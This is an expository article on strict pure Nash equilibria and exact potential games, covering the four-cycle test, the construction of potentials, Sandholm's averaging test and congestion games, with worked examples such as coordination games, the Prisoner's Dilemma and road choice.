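# Strict Pure Nash Equilibria: When a Game Has One and How Potential Functions Help

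## Strict and non-strict equilibria in finite games

A strict pure Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player in a game, such that any player who switches alone ends up worse off. A game is any situation in which a player's result depends on the choices of others as well as their own, such as firms setting prices or drivers choosing roads. In a Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome, no player can do better by switching alone. The equilibrium is pure if no player chooses at random, and strict if no player has an alternative that is equally good. Some games have several strict pure equilibria and many have none.

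### The definitions

The theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act independently, without forming coalitions. A finite normal-form game has players 1, …, n, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function uᵢ for each player i, which gives player i a number for every combination of strategies. A profile s = (s₁, …, sₙ) contains one strategy for each player. The symbol s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, so s = (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

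In a unilateral deviation exactly one player switches, from sᵢ to some other strategy tᵢ. The resulting profile (tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is a neighbour of s, and the deviator's gain is uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s), which may be negative. A profile s is a pure Nash equilibrium if no deviation has a positive gain:

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy tᵢ of that player.

It is a strict equilibrium if every deviation has a negative gain:

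uᵢ(s) > uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every tᵢ ≠ sᵢ.

The margin of a strict equilibrium is the smallest loss that any unilateral deviation causes the deviator:

δ(s) = the minimum, over all players i and all tᵢ ≠ sᵢ, of uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The two inequalities differ only in whether they allow a tie, where a player is indifferent between two strategies while the others' strategies stay fixed: uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ). One of Nash's examples has both kinds of equilibrium. Two players have two strategies each, and both receive 1 at the profile (a, α) and 0 at the other three. (a, α) is a strict equilibrium, with margin 1. At (b, β), a player who switches alone still receives 0, so (b, β) is a pure equilibrium but not a strict one. Nash presented it as a case of instability.

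Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy xᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on one of them. When players randomise independently according to a profile x of mixed strategies, uᵢ(x) is player i's expected payoff, the sum over all pure profiles of the payoff at each profile times its probability. The profile x is a mixed Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every player i and every mixed strategy yᵢ.

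### Strict equilibria are pure

Suppose that at an equilibrium x player i puts positive probability on two or more strategies. Player i's expected payoff is then the average of those strategies' payoffs against x₋ᵢ, weighted by their probabilities. If one of them had a lower payoff than the best strategy available, player i could raise the average by moving its probability to the best one, and x would not be an equilibrium. So every strategy in the mixture gives the equilibrium payoff. Nash states that a strategy profile is an equilibrium if and only if each player uses only pure strategies that are optimal against the other players' strategies. Player i can therefore switch to any single strategy in the mixture without changing its payoff, so x is not strict. It follows that no player mixes in a strict equilibrium.

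Authors define strict equilibrium in two equivalent ways. *Learning in Games with Quantized Payoff Observations* (2022) requires every deviation, including mixed ones, to lower the deviating player's payoff, and then observes that the equilibrium must be pure. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) starts from a pure profile and tests only pure deviations. Testing pure deviations is enough because a mixed deviation's expected loss is the average of the losses from the strategies it mixes. If every pure deviation loses at least δ > 0, a mixture that puts probability q > 0 on strategies other than the equilibrium one loses at least qδ, which is positive.

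A mixed equilibrium cannot be strict, because a player who mixes is indifferent among the strategies in the mixture. It can still be "quasi-strict", a term *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) uses for an equilibrium at which every strategy outside a player's mixture earns strictly less than those in it.

### Two questions instead of one

At a pure equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. If the game has no ties, every such deviation lowers the player's payoff, so the equilibrium is strict. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) makes the same argument for games between large populations, where every pure equilibrium is strict if there are no payoff ties at pure states.

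A strict equilibrium is a pure equilibrium in which no player has another strategy that does equally well against the others' equilibrium strategies. Whether a pure equilibrium is strict therefore depends only on the payoffs at the equilibrium and those after a single player deviates from it. Nash's example has many ties, but (a, α) is strict because none of them is between a player's payoff at (a, α) and that player's payoff from deviating. An equilibrium can also be strict when a player is indifferent between two deviations, as long as both are worse than the equilibrium strategy.

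When the payoffs in a table can be any numbers, the absence of ties is generic, meaning that it holds for all games except a set of measure zero. This is because each possible tie is one equation between two payoffs, and a finite number of such equations cannot fill the space of all games. Abbadi and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can remove every tie. In *Preference graphs*, a survey of the graph-based approach to games, Biggar and Shames (2025) mostly use tie-free games as examples for simplicity.

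When a game's payoffs come from a set of rules, the rules often create ties. A bidder who loses a first-price auction with a bid of 3 would also have lost with a bid of 2, and pays nothing either way. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, accordingly class auctions and contests as non-generic. Ties also arise in game trees, where players move in turn, because two strategies that differ only at a decision point that play never reaches give identical payoffs. In these applications, one has to check for ties rather than assume there are none.

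### Checking a payoff table

A profile is strict exactly when each player's strategy is the unique best reply to the others' strategies. That gives a direct procedure.

1. For each player and each combination of the others' strategies, compare the payoffs that the player's own strategies yield. Mark the highest payoff if it is unique. If several payoffs share first place, give each of them an equals sign instead.
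2. A cell in which every player's payoff has the unique mark is a strict equilibrium. A cell in which every payoff has a mark or an equals sign, with at least one equals sign among them, is a pure equilibrium but not a strict one.
3. At each strict equilibrium, subtract from each player's payoff the second-highest payoff in the same comparison. The smallest of these differences is the margin.

In a two-player table the row player's payoff comes first in each cell. The row player's comparisons run down the columns, and the column player's run along the rows. Here is a coordination game, in which both players want to make the same choice, with the unique best replies in bold:

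| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **4**, **3** | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | **2**, **3** |

The row player gets 4 from A and 0 from B against column A, and 1 from A and 2 from B against column B. The column player gets 3 rather than 1 by matching row A, and 3 rather than 0 by matching row B. Two cells, (A, A) and (B, B), have both marks, so both are strict equilibria. At (A, A), the row player would lose 4 by switching and the column player would lose 2, so the margin is 2. At (B, B), the losses are 1 and 3, so the margin is 1.

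In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | **1**, −1 | −1, **1** |
| **Tails** | −1, **1** | **1**, −1 |

In matching pennies, every cell of the payoff table has exactly one best-response mark. The loser in each cell would gain 2 by switching, so the game has no pure equilibrium. It also has no ties, which would make any pure equilibrium strict but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The game's only equilibrium is mixed. If the row player shows heads with probability p, the column player expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, and is willing to mix only when p = 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the row player, so at the equilibrium both players choose each side with probability 1/2 and expect 0. The equilibrium is not strict, because neither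 player would lose anything by switching to always playing heads.

A third table passes the first test and fails the second:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | **2**, 1 (=) | 0, 1 (=) |
| **B** | 1, **2** | **1**, 0 |

The only pure equilibrium is (T, L). The row player would lose 1 by deviating, but the column player receives 1 from either L or R, so the equilibrium is not strict. The tie also creates a family of equilibria in which the row player plays T and the column player plays L with any probability q from 1/2 to 1, because T earns 2q and B earns 1. The equilibria with q strictly between 1/2 and 1 are quasi-strict, but the pure equilibrium at q = 1 is not.

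One can always break such a tie by changing a payoff slightly, but the direction of the change can determine whether the game has a pure equilibrium. If the column player's payoff at (T, R) is 0.99, then (T, L) is a strict equilibrium with margin 0.01. If the payoff is 1.01, the column player switches from L to R, the row player responds with B, the column player returns to L, and the row player returns to T, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

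### What Nash's theorem guarantees

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. The proof starts from an arbitrary mixed profile and adjusts it. For one player, let x(a) be the probability of pure strategy a, and let g(a) be the amount the player would gain by switching to a outright, or zero if the switch would not pay. With G as the sum of g over all the player's strategies, the adjusted probability is

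(x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + G).

The adjustment shifts probability toward strategies that do better than the current mixture. It is continuous and maps the set of mixed profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. At that profile, each player uses at least one strategy that earns no more than the player's mixture. For this strategy g is zero, so the adjustment changes its probability from x(a) to x(a)/(1 + G). Since the profile is unchanged, these must be equal, so G is zero for every player. No player can therefore gain by switching, and the profile is an equilibrium.

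The fixed point can lie anywhere among the mixed profiles, and the argument gives no reason for it to be pure. In matching pennies, the adjustment at (Heads, Heads) raises the column player's probability of tails from 0 to 2/3 in one step. The proof cannot be restricted to pure profiles, because they are isolated points and Brouwer's theorem needs a connected region without holes. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, notes that conditions both necessary and sufficient for a pure equilibrium remain scarce. The marking procedure trivially provides such a condition, but it requires the whole table.

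### How the table grows

If n players have m strategies each, the game has mⁿ profiles, and its table contains n·mⁿ payoffs. Two profiles are neighbours if they differ in only one player's strategy. Bichler and colleagues give the number of neighbouring pairs as half the number of profiles times the sum of (mᵢ − 1) over all players, where mᵢ is player i's number of strategies. The half avoids counting each pair twice.

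| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Payoffs | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 590,490 | 590,490 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 10,485,760 |

Checking the whole table for strict equilibria takes work proportional to the number of payoffs, because each payoff enters exactly one comparison and a single pass finds the highest and second-highest entries. The number of payoffs, however, grows exponentially with the number of players. With 20 players and two strategies each, the table has about a million cells, while verifying one proposed profile takes only 20 comparisons. A structural property is therefore useful if it points to a candidate, or guarantees that an equilibrium exists, without a search through the whole table.

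### The graph of deviations

A payoff table shows each player's incentives along a different dimension, and it is hard to read with more than two players. A graph shows all the incentives together. Each profile is a point, an edge joins every pair of neighbours, and the label on the edge is the deviator's gain. The sign of the gain depends on the direction of the move, so a deviation that gains 2 loses 2 when reversed. An arrow usually shows the profitable direction. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call this the game graph in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Bichler and colleagues call it the response graph, and Biggar and Shames call it the weighted preference graph.

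At a pure equilibrium, no outgoing edge has a positive label. At a strict equilibrium, all outgoing labels are negative, and the margin is the size of the one closest to zero. The coordination game is a square in which every arrow points to either (A, A) or (B, B). Matching pennies is a square whose arrows form a cycle, each with a gain of 2.

In a game with three players and two strategies each, the strategy profiles are the corners of a cube, and each edge is a change of strategy by one player. Candogan and colleagues describe a road-sharing game of this kind in which player s loses 2 for each other driver on the same road, driver d₁ loses 1 when sharing with d₂, and d₂ receives 1 when sharing with d₁. On each of the eight edges where d₁ or d₂ moves, the mover gains 1 in one direction. These edges form two cycles like the one in matching pennies, one for each road s can choose. On two of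 the four edges where s moves, s gains 4 by leaving a road shared with both other drivers. The other two are ties, since s shares with one driver on either road. The game has no pure equilibrium, because d₁ gains by switching whenever d₁ and d₂ share a road, and d₂ gains by switching whenever they don't.

When payoffs tie, the dead ends depend on how the arrows are drawn. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, distinguishes two graphs. One has arrows only for strict improvements, and its dead ends are the pure equilibria. The other has arrows for every move to a best reply, including moves between tied best replies, and its dead ends are exactly the strict equilibria. Abbadi and colleagues draw an arrow for every deviation that does not lower the deviating player's payoff, so their dead ends are also the strict equilibria. Biggar and Shames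 identify dead ends with pure equilibria, but this is exact only for games without ties because they draw a tie as a pair of opposite arrows. In the third table above, (T, L) is a dead end if arrows mark only strict improvements, but not under the other conventions.

The graph keeps only the differences between payoffs. These are enough to find the equilibria, as Candogan and colleagues stress, because the definitions use only differences, but they don't show how well the players fare. Suppose we add 10 to the row player's payoff in the coordination game whenever the column player chooses B, and 10 to the column player's payoff whenever the row player chooses B. The labels don't change and both equilibria keep their margins, but the total payoff at (B, B) rises from 5 to 25, while at (A, A) it stays at 7. Biggar and Shames give the general result that a change of this kind can make any chosen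 profile the one with the highest total payoff.

The labels can also be summed along a path. The labels around the coordination square, from (A, A) through (B, A), (B, B) and (A, B) and back, are −4, +3, −1 and +2, which sum to zero. The labels around the matching pennies square, in the direction of the arrows, sum to 8. Only the coordination game has an exact potential, which is a function on profiles whose change along every edge equals the label.

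## Testing a game for a potential function and constructing it

A function P on profiles is an exact potential if every unilateral deviation changes it by the deviator's gain:

P(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i, all strategies sᵢ and tᵢ, and every s₋ᵢ.

Monderer and Shapley introduced the general definition in *Potential Games* (1996). In the coordination game above, P can take the values 0 at (A, A), −2 at (A, B), −4 at (B, A) and −1 at (B, B). For example, the row player loses 4 by moving from (A, A) to (B, A), and P falls by 4.

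A finite game with an exact potential P always has a pure equilibrium. P reaches its maximum at some profile, and no player can raise P by deviating alone from that profile, so no player can raise their own payoff that way either. If every unilateral deviation from the profile lowers P, the equilibrium is strict.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives an equivalent form of the definition that is often easier to use:

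uᵢ(s) = P(s) + Wᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

In a game with an exact potential P, each player's payoff uᵢ is the sum of P, which is the same for all players, and a term Wᵢ that depends only on what the others do. This is equivalent to the definition of an exact potential because uᵢ − P stays the same when player i alone changes strategy, so it cannot depend on sᵢ. The bonuses of 10 that we added to the coordination game are part of Wᵢ, so they did not change the graph.

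### The four-cycle test

A closed path is a sequence of unilateral deviations that ends at the profile where it began. If the game has an exact potential P, each deviator's gain equals the change in P, so the gains along a closed path sum to zero because P returns to its starting value. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the gains sum to zero around every closed path.

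Even a small table has a very large number of closed paths, but Monderer and Shapley showed that it is enough to check those with four deviations. Player i switches from x to x′, player j switches from y to y′, then i switches back and j switches back, while everyone else stays put. Leaving the other players' strategies out of the notation, the condition is

[uᵢ(x′, y) − uᵢ(x, y)] + [uⱼ(x′, y′) − uⱼ(x′, y)] + [uᵢ(x, y′) − uᵢ(x′, y′)] + [uⱼ(x, y) − uⱼ(x, y′)] = 0.

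The condition must hold for every pair of players i and j, every two strategies of each, and every combination of the other players' strategies. Rearranging the terms shows that j's switch must change i's gain from switching by the same amount as i's switch changes j's gain. Luckraz describes the condition as the discrete analogue of the equality of mixed partial derivatives.

To see why four deviations are enough, we can rearrange any path from a profile z to a profile s using two operations that leave the total gain unchanged.

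- If player i moves and player j moves next, let j move first instead. The path still connects the same two profiles, and the four-cycle condition makes the gains of the two moves add up to the same amount in either order.
- If one player moves twice in a row, replace the two moves with one. The payoff at the intermediate profile cancels, so the total is again the same.

Swaps can bring all of player 1's moves to the front, where they merge into a single move from z₁ to s₁. Player 2's moves come next, and so on. Every path from z to s therefore reduces to the same short path, in which the players move in numerical order, each at most once, so all paths from z to s have the same total gain. If the path is closed, z and s are the same profile, so the short path has no moves and the total gain is zero. Luckraz's proof also uses swaps of neighbouring moves.

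Since the condition involves only two players at a time, a game with many players needs no separate test for interactions among three or more. Liu and Zhu (2015) state in *On Potential Equations of Finite Games* that a finite game has an exact potential if and only if every two-player game obtained by fixing everyone else's strategies has one.

A game can fail the test and still have a pure equilibrium. The third table of the previous section has its equilibrium at (T, L), but the gains around the square (T, L), (T, R), (B, R), (B, L) are 0, 1, 2 and 1. They sum to 4, not 0, so the game has no exact potential. Lowering the payoff at (T, R) to 0.99 makes the equilibrium strict, but the gains then sum to 3.99, so the game still has no exact potential.

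### Building the potential

The rearrangement argument also provides the construction.

1. Choose any profile z as a reference and set P(z) = 0.
2. For each profile s, start at z and switch the players one at a time from zᵢ to sᵢ. P(s) is the sum of the deviators' gains along the way.
3. Check that the route does not matter, either with the four-cycle test or by comparing the change in P with the deviator's gain on every edge of the graph.

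If the players switch in numerical order, step 2 gives

P(s) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(s₁, …, sᵢ, zᵢ₊₁, …, zₙ) − uᵢ(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, zᵢ, …, zₙ)].

*On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) proves that every exact potential satisfies this formula, with costs in place of payoffs.

Step 3 is necessary because step 2 produces a number for every profile even when the game has no potential. Matching pennies, for example, has no potential, and the total gain in going from (Heads, Heads) to (Tails, Tails) depends on who switches first. If the row player does, each player loses 2 by switching, for a total of −4, but if the column player does, each gains 2, for a total of 4. The difference of 8 is the sum of the gains around the cycle.

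Sen (2018), in *Potential games, path independence and Poisson's binomial distribution*, works through a game that passes. Three firms choose how many units of a good to sell. Firms 1 and 2 can sell at most one unit each, and firm 3 at most two. The price is 6 minus the total number of units, production is free, and a firm's payoff is its revenue. Take the profile in which nobody sells as the reference, and consider (1, 0, 2), where firm 1 sells one unit and firm 3 sells two. If firm 1 enters first, it gains 5, and firm 3 then gains 6 by selling two units at a price of 3. If firm 3 enters first, it gains 8, and firm 1 then gains 3. Both routes add up to 11, and the same agreement holds at every other profile. The potential depends only on firm 3's quantity and on the combined quantity of firms 1 and 2:

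| Firms 1 and 2 together | Firm 3 sells 0 | Firm 3 sells 1 | Firm 3 sells 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| **1** | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| **2** | 9 | 12 | 13 |

The maximum is 13, reached when every firm sells as much as it can. Firm 3 would lose 1 by selling one unit fewer, and a firm making any other deviation would lose more, so this is a strict equilibrium with margin 1.

The choice of reference profile affects P only by a constant. If P and Q are both exact potentials of the same game, any unilateral deviation changes both by the deviator's gain, so P − Q stays the same. Switching the players' strategies one at a time leads from any profile to any other, so P − Q has the same value at every profile. Adding a constant to an exact potential also gives another exact potential, so only the differences between a potential's values have a meaning in the game.

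### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other one does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Monderer and Shapley use these payoffs, with the unique best replies in bold:

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | **1**, **1** | **9**, 0 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, **9** | 6, 6 |

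Start at mutual cooperation. The row player gains 3 by defecting, and the column player then gains 1 by defecting as well. The row player loses 1 by going back to cooperation, and the column player loses 3 by doing the same. The four gains sum to zero, and with only one square to check the game has an exact potential. Setting P = 0 at mutual cooperation gives

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
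| **Defect** | 4 | 3 |
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |

The potential P is highest at mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium, and lowest at the profile with the highest total payoff. This is possible because each player's payoff equals P plus a term that depends only on the other player's choice, which is 6 if the other player cooperates and −3 if the other player defects. Switching from cooperation to defection therefore changes a player's own payoff only through P, but it lowers the other player's payoff by 9 in addition to the change in P.

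For two players, the test needs only the difference between the payoffs in each cell. Let r(x, y) be the column player's payoff minus the row player's. The four-cycle condition becomes

r(x, y) − r(x′, y) − r(x, y′) + r(x′, y′) = 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the differences are 0 and −9 in the top row and 9 and 0 in the bottom row. The game passes the test because 0 − 9 + 9 + 0 = 0. A game is symmetric if exchanging the players' roles exchanges their payoffs. Every symmetric game with two players and two strategies passes, because r is zero on the diagonal and the other two entries cancel.

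This does not extend to three strategies. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The square in which both players choose between rock and paper passes the test. But if the row player chooses between rock and paper while the column player chooses between paper and scissors, the gains around the square are 1, 1, 2 and 2, which sum to 6. Checking only the squares in which both players use the same two strategies would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that the game has a potential.

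### How many equations to check

Many of the four-cycle equations follow from others. Sandholm reports Hino's result that, once each player's strategies are numbered, it is enough to check squares made of consecutive strategies, because the sum around a larger square is the total of the sums around the small squares inside it. For two players with k₁ and k₂ strategies, Liu and Zhu instead check the squares that contain both the last row and the last column. In this two-player case, both tests use (k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1) equations.

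With three or more players, Hino's selection still contains redundant equations. For three players with two strategies each, the strategy profiles form a cube, and each of its six faces is a four-cycle. If we follow every face anticlockwise as seen from outside, we traverse each edge once in each direction. The sums around the six faces therefore add up to zero, so if five of them are zero, the sixth is too.

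Sen's algorithm removes this redundancy. It gives each player a reference strategy and starts from the profile in which everyone plays their own. It then goes through the profiles where one player has switched to another strategy, then two, and so on. A profile where t players have switched can be reached from the previous level in t ways, so checking that they all give the same potential value takes t − 1 equations. With n players and k strategies each, the total is (n − 1)kⁿ − nkⁿ⁻¹ + 1 equations. Sandholm obtains the same number from the dimensions of the space of all games and the subspace of potential games, which shows that no shorter list of linear equations can test for a potential.

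| Players | Strategies | All four-cycles | Hino | Sen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 each | 2,025 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 each | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 3 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 each | 11,520 | 11,520 | 4,097 |
| 10 | 3 each | 2,657,205 | 1,180,980 | 334,612 |

The row with 2, 2 and 3 strategies is the three-firm game. The number of equations depends on how many players there are and how many strategies each has, not just on the number of profiles. A game with 16 profiles needs 17 equations if four players have two strategies each, but only 7 if two players have eight and two strategies.

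A procedure with fewer equations is not always better, because it may need more storage. Building a candidate potential requires storing a value for many profiles at once, whereas a four-cycle test can check a few payoffs at a time and then discard them. In practice, Sandholm prefers Hino's version to his own because it needs less storage and setup.

Even one equation makes exact potentials rare, because payoffs drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfy it with probability zero. Generic games in which two or more players each have at least two strategies therefore don't have an exact potential. When a game does have one, it usually comes from the rules that determine the payoffs.

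### Sandholm's test with averages

Sandholm's alternative compares whole payoff matrices instead of following paths. For a two-player game, it takes each entry of the row player's payoff matrix, subtracts its row average and column average, and adds the average of the entire matrix. It does the same with the column player's matrix. The game has an exact potential if and only if the two resulting matrices are equal.

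The averaging removes every term that depends on only one player's strategy. If the game has a potential P, the row player's payoff is P plus a term that depends only on the column, and the column player's payoff is P plus a term that depends only on the row, so both matrices reduce to the same centred version of P. Conversely, if the centred matrices are equal, the two payoff functions differ only by a function of the row plus a function of the column. Subtracting the column function from the row player's payoff gives an exact potential.

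In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's payoffs are 1 and 9 in the top row and 0 and 6 in the bottom row. The row averages are 5 and 3, the column averages are 0.5 and 7.5, and the overall average is 4. The top left entry becomes 1 − 5 − 0.5 + 4 = −0.5, and the centred matrix has −0.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The column player's payoffs give the same matrix, so the game passes the test for a potential function.

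The potential at each outcome is the centred matrix entry plus two corrections. The first is the row player's average payoff in that row minus the overall average, and the second is the column player's average payoff in that column minus the overall average. Here each correction is 1 for defecting and −1 for cooperating. The potential is therefore 1.5 at mutual defection, 0.5 at the two mixed outcomes and −2.5 at mutual cooperation. These are the values 4, 3, 3 and 0 shifted down by 2.5 so that they sum to zero.

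With more players, one can run the matrix comparison for each pair of players while holding everyone else's strategies fixed. Sandholm also gives a version that produces the potential directly. It splits an n-player game into 2ⁿ component games, one for each set of "active" players, and averages over the other players' choices. The game has an exact potential if and only if all active players have identical payoffs in every component, and the potential is the sum of these shared payoffs.

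### When a rescaled payoff fails the test

All these tests compare one player's gains with another's, so they depend on the units of each player's payoff. If we double the row player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leave the column player's unchanged, the gains around the square become 6, 1, −2 and −3. These sum to 2, so the game no longer has an exact potential. But the players' preferences and best replies are the same as before, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.

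This can easily happen by accident, for instance if one firm's profits are in thousands of dollars and another's in thousands of euros, or if one player's score runs from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 100. *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024) covers such cases with a weighted potential, where uᵢ(s) = wᵢP(s) + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ) and each player has a positive weight wᵢ. In the altered Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player's weight is 2, so dividing that player's payoffs by 2 restores the exact potential.

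Rounding can break the equality too. Each four-cycle uses eight payoffs, so if the table rounds them to the nearest 0.01, the sum can be off by up to 0.04 even when the true payoffs satisfy the equation. A sum of 0.3 is therefore evidence against a potential, but rounding alone could produce a sum of 0.03.

A game that fails the test has no exact potential, but it may still have an ordinal one. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026) point out in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* that every exact potential is also an ordinal potential, which has to match only the signs of the gains, but the converse is false.

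### Congestion games

For some games, the rules guarantee that a potential exists, so there is no need to test the payoff table. The best-known class is congestion games, introduced in Rosenthal's *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973). A congestion game has a finite set of resources, such as roads, and each strategy is a set of resources to use, such as a route. If k players use resource r, each incurs a cost cᵣ(k), which depends only on how many players use r. Player i's payoff at profile s is minus the sum of cᵣ(nᵣ(s)) over the resources that i uses, where nᵣ(s) is the number of players using r at s.

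To derive the potential, imagine that the players join an empty network one after another, and that each pays the costs that apply at the moment of joining. On resource r the first user pays cᵣ(1), the second pays cᵣ(2), and so on. The total is therefore the same whatever the order of joining. Its negative is Rosenthal's potential:

P(s) = −Σᵣ [cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ(s))].

The order in which players join does not matter, so we can treat any player i as the last. Player i's cost on joining is then its cost at s, which is −uᵢ(s), and the costs counted for the earlier players depend only on those players' strategies. So P(s) equals uᵢ(s) plus a term that does not depend on sᵢ, which is the second form of the definition. This argument works for any cost functions, including those that decrease as more players use a resource.

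Suppose three drivers each choose between roads X and Y. A driver on X gets a payoff of −n, where n is the number of drivers on X, and a driver on Y always gets −2.5. When two drivers take X and the third takes Y, the potential is −(1 + 2) − 2.5 = −5.5.

| Drivers on X | Cost to each driver on X | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | −5.5 | 6.5 |
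| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9 |

Every neighbour of a profile with two drivers on X has one or three drivers there and a potential of −6. Leaving X raises a driver's cost from 2 to 2.5, and leaving Y raises it from 2.5 to 3, so the profile is a strict equilibrium with margin 0.5. There are three such equilibria, one for each choice of the driver on Y. The total cost is lowest with only one driver on X, but then either driver on Y would gain 0.5 by switching, since that gain doesn't include the extra cost to the driver already on X.

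The road-sharing game of Candogan and colleagues looks similar, but it is not a congestion game because its costs depend on who shares the road. The gains around each cycle formed by drivers d₁ and d₂ sum to 4, so the game has no exact potential.

The joining argument can also work when players use different amounts of a resource. *Interbank Lending Games* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models banks that divide their spare cash among borrowers, where each borrower's interest rate falls linearly with the total amount it receives. The potential is computed by adding the lenders one at a time and valuing each loan at the rate that would apply if only that lender and the earlier ones had lent. Sen's three-firm game has the same structure, with units of a good instead of loans.

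The exact potential depends on the linear price. In Sen's game, the price is 5, 4 or 3 when the firms sell one, two or three units in total. Suppose the price at three units is 2 instead of 3. The gains on the way to (1, 0, 2) then add up to 5 + 4 = 9 if firm 1 enters first and 8 + 2 = 10 if firm 3 does. Because these totals differ, the game no longer has an exact potential.

Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game, meaning that the two have the same payoffs once we rename the strategies. One way to build the congestion game is to write each player's payoff as uᵢ(s) = P(s) + Wᵢ(s₋ᵢ), where P is the potential and Wᵢ depends only on the other players' strategies. The construction then uses two kinds of resource, with negative costs where a payoff is positive.

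- For each profile t, create a resource that player i uses whenever i plays tᵢ. It pays each user P(t) if all n players use it and nothing otherwise. At profile s only the resource for s has n users, so everyone receives P(s).
- For each player i and each combination t₋ᵢ of the others' strategies, create a resource that i always uses and that any other player j uses unless j plays tⱼ. It pays Wᵢ(t₋ᵢ) to a lone user and nothing otherwise. Player i is alone on it only when the others play exactly t₋ᵢ, so across all these resources i receives Wᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

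Adding the two gives each player's original payoff. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this takes four resources of each kind. These resources don't correspond to anything a prisoner could use up or crowd, so we can't use the theorem to identify which situations involve congestion in the everyday sense.

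## When the maximum of a potential is a strict equilibrium

In each worked example above that has an exact potential, the profile with the highest potential is a strict equilibrium. Every finite game with an exact potential has a pure equilibrium, but ties can keep that equilibrium from being strict.

### The existence proof

A finite game with an exact potential P always has a profile s* at which P is highest, and, as the previous section explained, no player can gain by deviating from it. In symbols, for every player i and every strategy tᵢ,

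uᵢ(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s*) = P(tᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) − P(s*) ≤ 0.

Unlike Nash's existence proof, this one needs neither randomisation nor a fixed-point theorem.

The proof compares s* only with its neighbours, so it also works for any local maximum, meaning a profile whose potential is at least as high as that of each neighbour. Conversely, no deviation from a pure equilibrium raises P, so every pure equilibrium is a local maximum. The pure equilibria of a potential game are therefore exactly the local maxima of P.

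For strict equilibria, a strict inequality replaces the weak one. When player i deviates from s to a neighbour t, the loss is uᵢ(s) − uᵢ(t) = P(s) − P(t). All these losses are positive exactly when P(s) > P(t) for every neighbour t, and the smallest of them is the margin:

δ(s) = the minimum, over all neighbours t of s, of P(s) − P(t).

In the coordination game, the potential at (A, A) exceeds its values at the neighbouring profiles by 2 and 4, and the potential at (B, B) exceeds its neighbours' values by 1 and 3. The smaller difference at each profile is its margin, so the margins are 2 and 1, the same as in the payoff table. With a weighted potential the same profiles are strict, but one has to multiply each difference by the deviating player's weight before taking the minimum.

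If P has only one maximiser, that profile is a strict equilibrium, and its margin is at least the gap between the highest and second-highest values of P. The margin can be larger. In the coordination game, the two highest values are 0 at (A, A) and −1 at (B, B), so the gap is 1, but the margin at (A, A) is 2 because (B, B) is not a neighbour.

### Ties that leave no strict equilibrium

The simplest counterexample is a game in which every player always receives 0. A constant function is an exact potential for this game. Every profile is a pure equilibrium, but none is strict because no deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff.

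In another example two players always receive the same payoff, and only the row player's choice affects it:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The common payoff is a potential. Its maximisers are (T, L) and (T, R), which are neighbours, so the column player can switch between them without losing any payoff.

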